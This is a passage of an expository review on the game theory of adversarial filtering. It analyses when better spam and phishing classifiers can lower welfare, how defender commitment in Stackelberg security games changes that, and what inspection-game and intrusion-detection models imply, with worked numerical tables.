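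The loss occurs because, after the upgrade, it takes more attacks to make recipients check, and the provider has to keep blocking legitimate items to hold back the larger number of attacks. Recipients check nothing either before or after the upgrade, so the loss doesn't come from them becoming careless.

In this model, a filter beats having no filter only if it catches every attack. A weak filter goes unused and leaves welfare at 802, while a stronger but imperfect one leads to blocking and lowers welfare in proportion to its false alarms. A filter that caught every attack, with a false alarm rate of 5%, would give welfare of 950, since nothing malicious would get through at any volume. If it caught 99.9% of attacks instead, welfare would be 762, and attackers would send nearly 19 malicious items for every legitimate one. The gap is this large because the model lets attackers send unlimited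 amounts for free.

### Which improvements hurt

Theorem 6.2 shows that a better filter can lower welfare. If a filter's detection ratio is below Λ, then improving both of its error rates enough strictly lowers welfare in the best equilibrium. "Enough" means that there is some detection rate below 100% and some false alarm rate above zero such that every filter with a higher detection rate and a lower false alarm rate than these yields lower welfare than the original.

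The proof follows the steps above. A filter with a ratio below Λ can go unused in equilibrium, but a good enough filter cannot, because the provider would want to use it on the flagged items. Welfare is always lower in the equilibrium where the provider uses the filter than in the one where it goes unused. The theorem does not imply that every improvement lowers welfare, and some do not.

| Detection rate / false alarm rate | Detection ratio | What the provider does | Malicious items sent | Welfare |
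|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | Forwards everything | 20 | 802 |
| 60% / 15% | 4 | Forwards everything | 20 | 802 |
| 75% / 15% | 5 | Forwards everything | 20 | 802 |
| 80% / 15% | 5.3 | Blocks flagged items | 84 | 682 |
| 95% / 15% | 6.3 | Blocks flagged items | 336 | 682 |
| 95% / 5% | 19 | Blocks flagged items | 376 | 762 |
| 99% / 1% | 99 | Blocks flagged items | 1,958 | 794 |

Raising detection from 60% to 75% doesn't change welfare, because the provider still ignores the filter. Raising it from 75% to 80% lowers welfare by 120, the largest drop in the table, because the provider starts using a filter that still blocks 15% of legitimate items. After that, detecting more attacks has no effect, but reducing false alarms raises welfare. Moving from 80% detection with 15% false alarms to 99% detection with 1% false alarms would raise welfare by 112, leaving it 8 below its level when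 the provider ignored the filter.

The detection rate at which welfare drops depends on what the provider knows. Ball and colleagues say that their results also hold if the provider sees the attack volume before it chooses. In that case, with a false alarm rate of 15%, the drop comes at a detection rate of about 89% instead of 76%. Between those two rates, the attacker prefers to send so few items that the provider has no reason to block, and improving the filter raises welfare to about 832 before it falls to 682.

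These results fit poorly with Ball and colleagues' recommendation that improvements to filters be either large enough or combined with measures that make checking easier. Large improvements are the right way past the barriers when attack volume is fixed. But when the attacker chooses the volume, large improvements are the ones that lower welfare, and only a further reduction in false alarms limits the loss.

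Their advice to make checking easier works better here. If λ falls from 4 to 3, recipients start checking when about 1.04% of items are malicious, so the attacker can send only 10.5 malicious items per 1,000 legitimate ones. Welfare rises from 802 to 895 without a filter and from 762 to 850 with the 95%/5% filter. Recipients gain this much without checking more. In the last section, a lower λ could backfire by weakening the provider's promise to block, because that provider ignored the cost of checking. This provider takes that cost into account, so the problem does not arise.

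### What the result depends on

**Free attacks.** Ball and colleagues assume that attacks cost nothing, on the grounds that a generative AI model can produce many deepfakes and a cheap phishing kit can generate many fake emails. They add that their results still hold if attacks have a small cost. But with the 95%/5% filter, the attacker has to send an average of 20 items for each success, instead of one. If each item costs him more than a twentieth of what a success brings, attacking is no longer profitable, and the argument that he will restore the old mix fails.

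**Attack volume that recipients can see.** The attacker holds back only because recipients would notice if he sent more. If they couldn't see the volume, he would send more than they expected as long as they accepted everything. Checking wouldn't stop him either, because an imperfect check lets some malicious items through and he could send as many as he liked. In the only remaining equilibrium, recipients would accept nothing. Welfare would then be 0 with or without an imperfect filter, so a better filter couldn't lower it.

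Seeing the volume approximately might not be enough either. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that when one player moves first and another responds after observing that move, even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. In filtering, recipients who are sure that the attacker sends 19.8 items will attribute a slightly higher count to noise and keep accepting everything, so he has a reason to send more. *The Fragility of Commitment* similarly finds that when observation is accurate but has a small cost, the payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the second player could not observe the first player's move at all. This casts doubt on a model in which reading an email has an attention cost but learning the total number of attacks is free.

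There is good reason not to take this fragility too literally. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that Bagwell's conclusion holds only for pure strategies, in which players do not randomise. His game always has another equilibrium, in which players do randomise, and its outcome is close to the one under perfect observation when the noise is small. Ball and colleagues rule out randomisation by the attacker, so this result does not apply to their model as written, but it might apply to a modified version.

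The evidence on how people play also favours the first mover. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's, varying the quality of the signal about the first move. The results among experienced players did not support his prediction. *The Fragility of Commitment* likewise finds that the advantage returns if players are boundedly rational, for instance if they sometimes make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would hurt them more. Rough knowledge of the attack volume may therefore be enough to restrain a real attacker, though the proof assumes exact knowledge.

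**Recipients who respond exactly.** The example requires recipients to start checking as soon as malicious items exceed 1.94% of what they receive. If they don't start until the share reaches 5%, the attacker sends 52.6 items, and welfare without a filter falls to 474. Blocking then becomes worthwhile at a detection ratio of only 1.9, so the provider uses the 60%/15% filter, and welfare is 403. Replacing it with the 95%/5% filter raises welfare to 450. Both filters are worse than none, but switching to the better one no longer lowers welfare, because the provider no longer leaves the weaker one unused.

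Recipients may also differ. If λ is 3 for half of them and 4 for the other half, the attacker still does best by sending 19.8 items. This is past the point where the more careful half start to check, but he loses only about 2% of his successes among them and gains far more from the others. The careful half therefore check in equilibrium, which cannot happen when all recipients are alike (Theorem 6.1).

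*Phishing for Phools in the Internet of Things* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) models a possibly deceptive sender who broadcasts a message to an unknown number of receivers, only some of whom can detect deception. In some equilibria a deceptive sender always attacks, and in others the receivers force him to hold back. Receivers who are good at detecting deception can protect those who are not, so the sender's restraint may depend on a capable minority rather than on the average receiver.

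The example assumes a single attacker, who lowers his own chance of success if he sends so much that recipients start checking. Two rivals would each bear only part of that loss, so together they would send more. If they chose their volumes independently in the example, they would send 155 malicious items in total. Recipients would have to check, and welfare without a filter would be only 152. The provider would then use even the 60%/15% filter, and upgrading to the 95%/5% filter would raise welfare from 129 to 144. Ball and colleagues do not consider this case, but it matters for spam and phishing, where many groups compete for the same inboxes. As the number of rivals grows, the total volume approaches the point at which recipients ignore everything.

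Ball and colleagues compare the best equilibrium under one filter with the best equilibrium under another. With the 60%/15% filter, the provider forwards everything in the best equilibrium, but there is another equilibrium in which it blocks. If the attacker expects blocking, he sends 42 malicious items. At that volume, blocking prevents 252 in harm and loses 150 legitimate items, so the provider does better by blocking, and welfare is 682.

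For a provider already in that position, moving to the 95%/5% filter raises welfare from 682 to 762. The theorem's fall in welfare starts from 802, which is possible only if the provider was not using its weaker filter. This limits how far the theorem applies to companies that already block what their classifiers flag. For them, the model predicts that a better classifier raises welfare if it has fewer false alarms and makes no difference if it only catches more attacks.

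The model has a single round, in which everyone chooses once, with correct expectations about what the others will do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this idealises a world in which the players keep adapting to one another, and they chose it because such worlds are very hard to analyse. Real attackers take time to notice a new filter. If they need a month to adjust, the 95%/5% filter brings a gain of 138 in that month and a loss of 40 in each later month, so its cumulative effect stays positive for more than three further months. If a provider kept improving its filter, the cumulative effect might stay positive for much longer, and comparing equilibria would not show this.

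Over time, recipients may also adjust less smoothly than they do in a single round. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) models a social media platform where users decide how much attention to pay to stories before sharing them. When the share of true stories falls, users become more attentive, which partly offsets the decline. But an increase in the production of false stories can also make users stop sharing entirely, which amplifies the original shock. In Ball and colleagues' model, the attacker stops before recipients react at all, but an attacker who misjudged a changing audience could drive it away.

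Repeated play might also help the provider. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. If the opponents think there is some chance that this player always follows the strategy he would most like to commit to, and he is patient enough, he can expect to do almost as well as if he had committed to it. A provider facing a stream of short-lived attackers, all of whom could see how it had treated flagged items, might likewise earn a reputation for not blocking such items and keep welfare close to 802.

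## Why the result depends on whether the defender can commit

In Ball and colleagues' model, the provider cannot commit to forwarding flagged items, because it chooses its rule at the same time as the attacker chooses his volume. They point out that if the provider could commit to forwarding everything, welfare would not depend on the classifier's accuracy. A reputation for forwarding flagged items would work much like a commitment to forward them.

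Their result that better filters can lower welfare (Theorem 6.2) is therefore not about Stackelberg games in which the defender moves first, although many models of security take that form. In the running example, the provider loses from the upgrade unless it moves before the attacker:

| When the provider chooses its rule | Welfare with 60%/15% | Welfare with 95%/5% |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the attacker | 802 | 762 |
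| After seeing the attack volume | 802 | 762 |
| Before the attacker, with a rule that is public and binding | 802 | 802 |

### Why a defender who commits first cannot lose

The last row is an instance of a general argument, which has four premises:

1. The defender can run the better classifier so that it behaves exactly like the weaker one.
2. The defender can bind itself to a rule, and everyone else knows the rule and believes it.
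3. Everyone else responds to how the filter behaves, and responds in the same way to the same behaviour, whichever classifier produces it.
4. The defender chooses the rule that is best for itself, knowing how the others will respond.

The first three premises imply that a defender with the better classifier can get any result that was available with the weaker one. Even if attackers respond strongly to the filter, they behave as before when it does. The fourth premise implies that the defender gives up such a result only for one it likes at least as much, so its payoff cannot fall. This extends Blackwell's argument about lone decision-makers to a setting where other people react.

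A provider that can commit may still gain nothing from a classifier. In the example, it does best by ignoring the 95%/5% classifier and blocking nothing. If it blocked half of the flagged items, it would block 25 of every 1,000 legitimate ones, the attacker would send more to make up for the items blocked, and welfare would be 782.

A provider that can measure the attack volume can use better rules, which Ball and colleagues do not consider. Suppose it commits to forwarding everything if the attacker sends at most 18.8 malicious items, and to blocking flagged items if he sends more. If he exceeds the limit, the best he can do is send 376 and get 18.8 through, which is no better than staying within it. He therefore stays within it, and welfare is 812, slightly more than with no classifier. The threat is credible because a provider facing 376 malicious items wants to block them anyway. The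 promise not to block at 18.8 is hard to believe, because switching the filter on would prevent losses of 179 and cause losses of only 50.

### When information hurts the person who has it

Game theorists knew long before classifiers existed that information can harm the people who have it, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer described one way in 1971. Suppose one of two farmers will lose a harvest worth 100, but neither knows which. If they agree in advance to share, each is sure of 50. If a forecast names the unlucky farmer before they sign, the other will refuse to share. Before the forecast, each farmer then faces an even chance of 100 or nothing instead of a certain 50. The forecast does no harm if they have already signed a binding agreement.

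Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir studied the value of information in strategic conflicts in 1990, and a card game shows how that value can be negative. One player guesses aloud whether a hidden card is red or black, and then a second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets 2. If they differ, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the other colour, and each gets 3 on average. If the first player looks at the card while the second watches, the second does best to copy the first player's guess, so each gets 2. The first player is worse off for having looked, and would give up some winnings to be able to guess before looking.

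If the first player had looked in secret, he would have won 6 every time. A provider that acquired the 95%/5% classifier without attackers knowing would have welfare of 940 until they found out. In both cases, the harm occurs because the other side knows that the player or provider has the information and expects them to use it.

In 2003, Bruno Bassan and colleagues described a class of games in which more information benefits everyone, and Blackwell's single decision-maker is a special case. Ball and colleagues' finding for a fixed attack volume is similar, because a provider and recipients who want the same thing never lose from a better classifier.

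A better classifier also cannot cause a loss when the two sides' interests are completely opposed. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that in finite two-player games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, payoffs are the same whether the defender commits first or both sides move simultaneously. A better classifier cannot hurt a defender who commits, so in these games it cannot hurt one who doesn't. The loss in Ball and colleagues' model depends on the attacker wanting his messages accepted and not wanting to make email useless. An attacker who did want to make email useless would send so many messages that recipients ignored everything, and welfare would be 0 with either classifier.

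### Stackelberg security games

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender has too few guards to protect every target and commits to a random schedule. The attacker watches long enough to learn how often each target is guarded, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and then picks a target. Korzhyk and colleagues describe two systems built on such games. ARMOR helps police at Los Angeles International Airport place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and IRIS assigns US air marshals to flights.

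Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give a small example. One guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if either is successfully attacked, but the attacker gains 3 from A and only 1 from B. He gains nothing if he meets the guard. The defender's best schedule puts the guard at A three-quarters of the time and at B one-quarter, so the attacker's expected gain is 0.75 at either target. By guarding A slightly less, she ensures that he chooses A, where he will probably meet the guard. Her expected loss is 0.25.

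If the two sides chose at the same time, the guard would divide his time in almost the same way, but the attacker would choose each target half the time. The expected loss would be 0.5, twice what it is when the defender commits to a schedule. Without commitment, she could not steer the attacker to A, because if she were sure he would go there, she would keep the guard there all the time, and the attacker would switch to B.

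von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove for two-player games that a leader's payoffs are at least as high as the payoffs the same player gets when both move at once. Korzhyk and colleagues explain why. The leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in the simultaneous game, and the follower will then choose one of his best responses to it. The proof assumes that a follower who is indifferent chooses what suits the leader, which the leader can usually bring about by a tiny adjustment, as with the guard at A.

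This compares two orders of play for a given classifier, while the argument about better classifiers keeps the order of play fixed. Where both hold, a defender that upgrades and commits does at least as well as one that does neither. Filtering has a third player, the recipient, so the comparison between orders of play also requires the attacker and the recipients to settle on the responses that are best for the provider.

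Commitment can even make it worthwhile to choose an action that looks wrong whatever the other side does. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the leader chooses between a and b, and the follower between c and d:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | Leader 1, follower 1 | Leader 3, follower 0 |
| Leader plays b | Leader 0, follower 0 | Leader 2, follower 1 |

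The leader gets 1 more from a than from b whether the follower plays c or d, so if both move at once, she plays a, he plays c, and she gets 1. If she commits to b, he plays d and she gets 2. If she commits to tossing a coin between a and b, he is willing to play d and she gets 2.5 on average. A provider that has a good classifier and forwards flagged items is choosing something like b. Blocking would be better at the volume attackers send, but forwarding keeps that volume low.

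Korzhyk and colleagues doubt that every attacker learns the schedule before acting, since surveillance takes resources and some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe. They show that in a large class of security games, including the airport game, the best schedule to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. The defender can therefore use it without knowing whether anyone is watching. This result can fail when an attacker can hit several targets at once, and in their simulations of such attackers it failed fairly often.

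With filtering, however, a commitment to hold back from blocking is dangerous unless attackers know about it. A provider that forwards everything gets 802 if the attacker knows it will, but about −2,760 if he expects blocking and sends 376 items.

### Commitment applied to filters

In *Adversarial AI*, Vorobeychik (2016) regards the order of moves as the main conceptual contribution of security games, and argues that it applies beyond physical security, including to attacks on machine learning systems. Two studies of detection show how a defender uses the first move.

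*Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2015) models an organisation that sets a separate email filtering threshold for each employee. Spear phishers write to a few chosen people because mass mailings would raise an alarm. In the model, the attacker picks the employees with the highest expected damage, which is the chance that a message gets through multiplied by the damage it would do.

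If an organisation makes the email filter very strict for its most likely target, such as an accountant, an attacker who sees this may write to the personnel department instead. The organisation's best plan can be to filter the accountant's email less strictly than the threat to the accountant alone would suggest, and to tighten the filters of some people who are not under attack, until several employees are equally attractive targets. On two sets of real email data, Laszka and colleagues found lower losses with such thresholds than with thresholds that ignored the attacker's choice.

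A better classifier cannot hurt the organisation in this model. If the new classifier raises fewer false alarms at every miss rate, the organisation can keep each employee's miss rate where it was. The attacker cares only about miss rates and damage, so he targets the same people, and the organisation loses less legitimate mail.

In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) let the defender switch between thresholds at random. Their running example is an attacker who guesses passwords and decides how many to try per second. Faster guessing is more rewarding but easier to detect. If he knows the threshold, he can guess at a rate just below it. If he knows only how often the defender uses each threshold, every increase in speed adds to his risk of detection.

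They calculated the best strategies from the ROC curves of a real network intrusion detector, without running a live test. In their main set-up, the defender lost 15 for each false alarm, while an attacker gained up to 10 from an undetected attack, depending on its strength, and lost 2 if detected. Half of the attackers adapted to the detector. The benchmark was the best single threshold for a defender who knows that some attackers adapt.

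Across 34 ROC curves, switching randomly between thresholds improved the defender's result by 5% to 20%, averaging 15%, when the defender could commit to the probabilities. Without commitment, the improvement was 0.5% to 14%, averaging 9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from randomising, and commitment added about six percentage points on average. Switching between just two thresholds gave much of the benefit.

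In one solution with commitment, the defender spent 54% of the time using the threshold that was best against non-adapting attackers. Another 13.5% of the time, the defender used a threshold so strict that it flagged nearly 80% of innocent events. The adapting attackers responded by cutting the strength of their attacks by more than half. A security team might quietly skip the strict threshold when it was due, and if attackers noticed, they would go back to stronger attacks.

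### Where the guarantee fails

**The defender's interests differ from its users'.** The guarantee covers only the payoff of whoever commits. Suppose attackers send 10 malicious messages per 1,000 legitimate ones whatever happens, and recipients accept everything they receive. The provider counts fraud losses in full because fraud makes headlines, but counts a wrongly blocked message at only half the user's loss. If its classifier catches 60% of malicious messages and wrongly blocks 15% of legitimate ones, filtering prevents 60 of harm but causes a loss of 75 by the provider's count, so the provider leaves the filter off. If the classifier improves to catch 80% with the same false-positive rate, filtering prevents 80 of harm for the same counted loss of 75, and the provider turns it on. The provider gains 5, but users lose 150 in legitimate mail to avoid 80 of harm, which leaves them 70 worse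 off.

**Several defenders share the same attackers.** Each can try to divert attackers to the others. Suppose an attacker does 100 units of harm in total to two companies. He attacks the one with the looser filter, or both equally if their filters are alike. If both filters are loose, each company suffers 50 units of harm. A strict filter blocks some legitimate mail, and if both companies use one, the harm from attacks falls by a fifth, to 40 units each.

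With an old classifier, a strict filter blocks legitimate mail worth 110, so neither company wants one. A better classifier reduces that loss to 20. If only one company adopts the strict filter, it loses just 20, because the attacker moves to its rival, which loses 100. Both companies therefore adopt it, and each loses 60, compared with 50 under the old classifier. Either company could commit to its old filter, but it would then lose 100 because its rival would still adopt the strict one.

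*Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* finds a similar race in a model where several defenders choose their protection levels and one attacker then strikes the least protected target. Sometimes no equilibrium exists, but when one does, the defenders protect every target with certainty, which is generally more protection than is best for them as a group.

Email filtering may be less wasteful. *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik, 2016) studies independent, self-interested users who each choose a filter threshold. An equilibrium always exists when everybody moves at once, but may not exist when all users commit before the attacker moves. In either case, any equilibrium is unique and socially optimal. If independent users end up with the thresholds that a single defender would have committed to first on behalf of them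 all, the guarantee applies to them as a group, and a better classifier for everyone should not hurt them. The presence of shared attackers therefore does not by itself show that better classifiers will do harm, but it is a reason to examine the incentives in a particular market.

**An attacker can mislead a defender who is learning.** A defender who commits to a rule first has to know how attackers will respond, and often finds out by trying different rules and watching. In an example with one guard, Gan and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this by behaving as though A were worth only 1 to him, the same as B. The defender learns to divide the guard's time equally between A and B. The attacker then strikes A and gains 1.5 on average instead of 0.75, while the defender's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

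They prove that the attacker can always do best by steering the defender to the strategy that limits her worst-case loss. She could have worked out this strategy without knowing anything about him, so she gains nothing by learning. The model assumes that he keeps up the pretence indefinitely, and it leaves out any losses to either side while she learns. A provider that tunes its filter to the attacks it sees faces a similar risk, since attackers partly control what it sees.

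Gan and colleagues propose that the defender also commit to a policy for using what she learns. In the example, she could guard B 49% of the time instead of 50% whenever the attacker seems to value the targets equally. He would then have to attack B to keep up his pretence, and would gain only about 0.5, less than by behaving honestly. In randomly generated games, defenders usually lost little by ignoring manipulation. They lost much more when attackers could pose as someone whose gains exactly matched the defender's losses, and the best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of that loss.

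The owner of the 95%/5% classifier can match the error rates of the 60%/15% one by adding and removing flags at random, but this does not restore the old classifier, because the two can still flag different items. Matching the rates is enough when attackers choose only how much to send, as in Ball and colleagues' model. An attacker who also chooses what to send cares about which items get through. Lisý and colleagues make a related point about ROC curves. Engineers often randomise between two thresholds to get average error rates that no single threshold provides, but two filters with the same average rates can lead to quite different attacks when the attacker can adjust their strength.

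Suppose an old classifier catches 60% of scams, whether or not they contain links, and a new one catches 95% of scams with links but only 50% of those without. Both have false alarm rates of 5%. If half of last month's scams contained links, the new classifier catches 72.5% of them and looks better. But once scammers stop using links, it catches only 50%. Flagging extra messages at random would bring this back to 60%, but would also raise the false alarm rate to 24%. The operator can be sure of returning to its old catch rate and false alarm rate only if it has kept the old classifier working.

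### Could an operator leave a good classifier switched off?

Attackers could check such a promise fairly easily. A fraudster can open an account with the provider, send that account messages that any good classifier would flag, and see whether they arrive. It is more doubtful that the provider would keep the promise, since it could break it just by changing a setting.

If attackers take a month to respond to the 95%/5% filter and never trust the provider again, switching it on brings a one-time gain of 138, then a loss of 40 every month. The provider does better by holding back if it values a benefit next month at more than about 78% of the same benefit now, as most companies do. If attackers take a year to respond, the same threshold applies to benefits a year away, and a company under pressure to show results this quarter may not meet it.

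The calculation also assumes that the people in charge believe the model. Their records would include 19.8 successful frauds per 1,000 legitimate messages, 18.8 of which the classifier would have flagged, but not the hundreds of extra attacks that blocking would have provoked. If a customer lost her savings to a message that the company's software could have flagged, few managers would want to explain in court that they had forwarded it to discourage other fraudsters. Attackers can foresee this, which makes them less likely to believe the company's promise.

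A provider can more easily convince attackers that it won't use the better classifier if it never acquires one, because it then has nothing to switch on. This works only if attackers know that it lacks one and expect that to continue, which is hard to arrange when vendors sell good classifiers to anybody. Once attackers assume that every provider has a good classifier and uses it, they send 376 items to all of them. A provider that has gone without one is then better off buying it and blocking.

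## What changes when attacks are costly

The attacker in the running example responds to the 95%/5% filter by sending 376 malicious items to get 18.8 through. He can afford this because sending is free. Suppose instead that each item costs him k and each success brings him v. If the provider blocks flagged items and recipients accept the rest, an item succeeds with probability 1−π0. Attacking stops paying when (1−π0)·v is less than k, which means

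π0 > 1 − k/v.

If an item costs an attacker a tenth of what a success brings, he gives up once the filter catches more than 90% of items. The 95%/5% filter therefore deters him.

### Deterrence in the running example

Ball and colleagues do not work through this case, but a cost per item is easy to add to their model. With no filter, every item succeeds, so a cost of a tenth of the prize does not deter the attacker. He still sends 19.8 items per 1,000 legitimate ones, and welfare is still 802. If the provider commits to blocking everything that the 95%/5% classifier flags, the attacker sends nothing. The only loss is the 50 legitimate items blocked by mistake, so welfare is 950.

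A provider that cannot commit does almost as well as one that can. If the attacker sent nothing, every flag would be a false alarm, and the provider would want to stop blocking. If it stopped, the attacker would start sending again. In equilibrium, the provider therefore blocks flagged items only some of the time.

The provider has to stop 90% of malicious items to leave the attacker with nothing to gain. The classifier flags 95% of them, so the provider blocks 18 of every 19 flagged items. It is willing to block some flagged items and forward others only if both choices are equally good for its users. The flagged legitimate items are worth 50, so the flagged malicious ones must do 50 of harm, which happens when the attacker sends 5.3 items. Welfare is then 947, which is 145 more than with no filter, whereas the same filter lowered welfare by 40 when attacks were free.

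The next table shows how welfare depends on the detection rate if the false alarm rate is 5%, the provider cannot commit, and an item costs a tenth of the prize.

| Detection rate | What the provider does with flagged items | Malicious items sent | Welfare | Welfare if attacks were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Forwards them | 20 | 802 | 802 |
| 60% | Blocks them | 47 | 762 | 762 |
| 85% | Blocks them | 125 | 762 | 762 |
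| 91% | Blocks 99% of them | 5.5 | 945 | 762 |
| 95% | Blocks 95% of them | 5.3 | 947 | 762 |
| 99% | Blocks 91% of them | 5.1 | 949 | 762 |

At detection rates below 90%, the cost of attacking changes nothing, because attackers still profit from each item and send as many as they can without causing recipients to check. A filter with this false alarm rate lowers welfare if its detection rate is between about 25%, where the provider starts to use it, and 90%, where attackers give up.

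Ball and colleagues' results still hold when attacks have a small cost, but the better the filter, the smaller that cost must be. For a filter that catches 99.9% of attacks, the cost must be less than a thousandth of the prize. Their theorem that better filters can hurt (Theorem 6.2) covers every filter above some level of accuracy. With a fixed cost per item, it can't hold for all of those filters, because one close enough to perfect will make attacking unprofitable.

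A detection rate above 1−k/v is not always enough to deter the attacker. Suppose sending an item costs half of what a success brings, so the threshold is 50%. The 60%/15% filter exceeds it, but its detection ratio is below Λ, so the provider still prefers not to block when the attacker sends 19.8 items. The attacker knows this and isn't deterred, so welfare stays at 802. If the provider could commit to blocking five of every six flagged items, welfare would be 875. The provider needs commitment here to keep blocking after the attacks have stopped, whereas it needed commitment to hold back from blocking when attacks were free.

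Attackers also differ in their costs. The 95%/5% filter may deter a fraudster who writes every email himself but not one who has automated the work and pays a hundredth of the prize per item. The automated fraudster can send all 376 items alone, which brings welfare back to 762. Deterring most attackers may therefore achieve little if one attacker with low costs can send the whole volume.

### Inspection games and intrusion detection

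The provider's part-time blocking is typical of a much older problem, the inspection game between a customs inspector and a smuggler, which Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler studied. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) compares adversarial classification to this game. Constant searching wastes the inspector's effort because there is nothing to find, but never searching invites smuggling. In equilibrium, the inspector searches just often enough that smuggling is barely worthwhile, and the smuggler smuggles just often enough that searching is too.

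Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty for smuggling rises, the inspector searches less, but the amount of smuggling does not change. Similarly, in the running example, if the cost of an item rises from a tenth to a fifth of the prize, the attacker still sends 5.3 items, but the provider blocks 16 of every 19 flagged items instead of 18.

Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, apply this reasoning to programs that watch for misuse of a company's computers. In their model, users decide whether to hack the firm's system. The detection system raises alarms but does not stop anyone, and the firm decides which users to investigate by hand. The detection system deters hackers and benefits the firm only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, which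 depends on what hackers gain and what they risk. Below that value, it encourages hacking and leaves the firm worse off than having no detection system.

*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) gives formulas for a closely related model. A hacker gains μ from an intrusion but incurs a penalty β if the firm discovers it. If the firm investigates every user who triggers an alarm and no one else, hacking is not worthwhile once the detection rate exceeds μ/β. In the paper's numerical example, μ is 8 and β is 10, so the threshold is 80%.

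To see what happens on either side of this rate, suppose that an investigation costs the firm 1 and an intrusion does 20 of damage, half of which the firm recovers if it investigates. The formulas then give these results:

| Detection rate / false alarm rate | Users who hack | Whom the firm investigates | Firm's loss per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 10% | 80% of all users | 2,000 |
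| 60% / 15% | 19% | All flagged users and half of the others | 2,910 |
| 79% / 15% | 31% | All flagged users and 5% of the others | 4,102 |
| 81% / 15% | 2.0% | 99% of flagged users | 403 |
| 95% / 15% | 1.7% | 84% of flagged users | 345 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.6% | 84% of flagged users | 116 |

When the detection rate is below 80%, hackers still gain from hacking even if the firm investigates every alarm, so the firm also has to investigate some users the system hasn't flagged. Because the system has already flagged many of the hackers, the remaining users are fairly likely to be innocent. Investigating them is worthwhile only if hacking is common, so the hacking rate rises until it is. As the system improves, unflagged users become even more likely to be innocent, and the hacking rate has to rise further.

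Above 80%, the firm can deter hackers by investigating only flagged users. These users are suspicious enough to be worth investigating even when hacking is rare. The firm would stop investigating only if hacking became rarer still, so the hacking rate settles at a low level.

If the hacking rate had stayed at 10%, the firm could have used the 60%/15% system to investigate only flagged users, and its loss would have fallen from 2,000 to 1,595. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu call this benefit of better-targeted investigations the detection effect and show that it is always positive. They call the change in hacking the deterrence effect, which is negative below the critical rate and outweighs the detection effect. As in Ball and colleagues' model, a test on old data would show an improvement even though the system makes the firm worse off.

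*Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) uses an early version of this model and also finds that better accuracy can hurt. In part of the range where a detection system raises the firm's losses, making it more accurate raises them further. Greater accuracy also shrinks that range, so fewer firms are in it. Among firms that already benefit, cutting false alarms adds more value than raising the detection rate by the same amount. In the table, too, the detection rate determines whether the system helps, and above the critical rate, the false alarm rate largely determines how much it helps.

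### Why a well-configured detection system does no harm

The 2005 paper also shows that the firm never loses from a detection system it configures optimally, because it can make the system more sensitive, up to flagging everybody, which is the same as having no system. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu find that the best detection rate is exactly μ/β, because a higher rate causes more false alarms and isn't needed for deterrence.

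In the example, the system with a 60% detection rate and a 15% false alarm rate does harm because its threshold is too high. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume ROC curves on which the detection rate is a fixed power of the false alarm rate. On such a curve through this system's rates, the firm can lower the threshold to catch 80% of intrusions at a false alarm rate of 44%. This reduces its loss from 2,910 to 1,143, although the classifier is no better and most of the additional flags are wrong.

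Setting the system exactly at the critical rate is risky, because the firm has to guess what hackers gain and what they fear. Its loss is 3,358 at a detection rate of 79%, but 1,334 at 85%, only 191 more than at the optimum. A firm that is unsure of the critical rate should therefore aim somewhat above its estimate.

Good configuration also matters when a firm uses several classifiers. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu add a firewall, which blocks suspicious outsiders before they reach the system. With default settings, a firewall and a detection system that are each useful alone can be worth less together than just one of them. Once the detection system deters hackers, the firm may do better to let all outsiders in, but the firewall still turns legitimate ones away. This problem goes away if the firm configures both optimally.

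The deterrence in this model comes from the penalty, while in the filter example it came from the cost of sending. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra (2002), in *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture*, leave out the time that hackers spend choosing a target, saying that it would not change their results. It would lower the critical detection rate, though. If an attempt costs k and discovery brings a penalty F on top of the lost prize, attacking stops paying when

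π0 > (v − k)/(v + F).

If the prize is 100 and an attack costs 10, an attacker who faces no penalty gives up when the detection rate passes 90%. If detection brings a penalty of 100, he gives up when the rate passes 45%.

But penalties may be hard to impose. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume that nobody can punish the many outsiders whom a firewall turns away, so the firewall in their model deters no one. They also warn that a detection system is worth less than in their model if the firm has trouble enforcing penalties against the hackers it finds.

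### Attackers who hold back

In the models so far, attackers choose only whether to attack or how much to send. In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the attacker chooses among attacks that bring different rewards. An attacker who is detected keeps the reward but loses a fixed amount, such as the profits he would have made later. The defender sees features of each user's behaviour and decides which combinations to flag, knowing how often innocent users produce each one.

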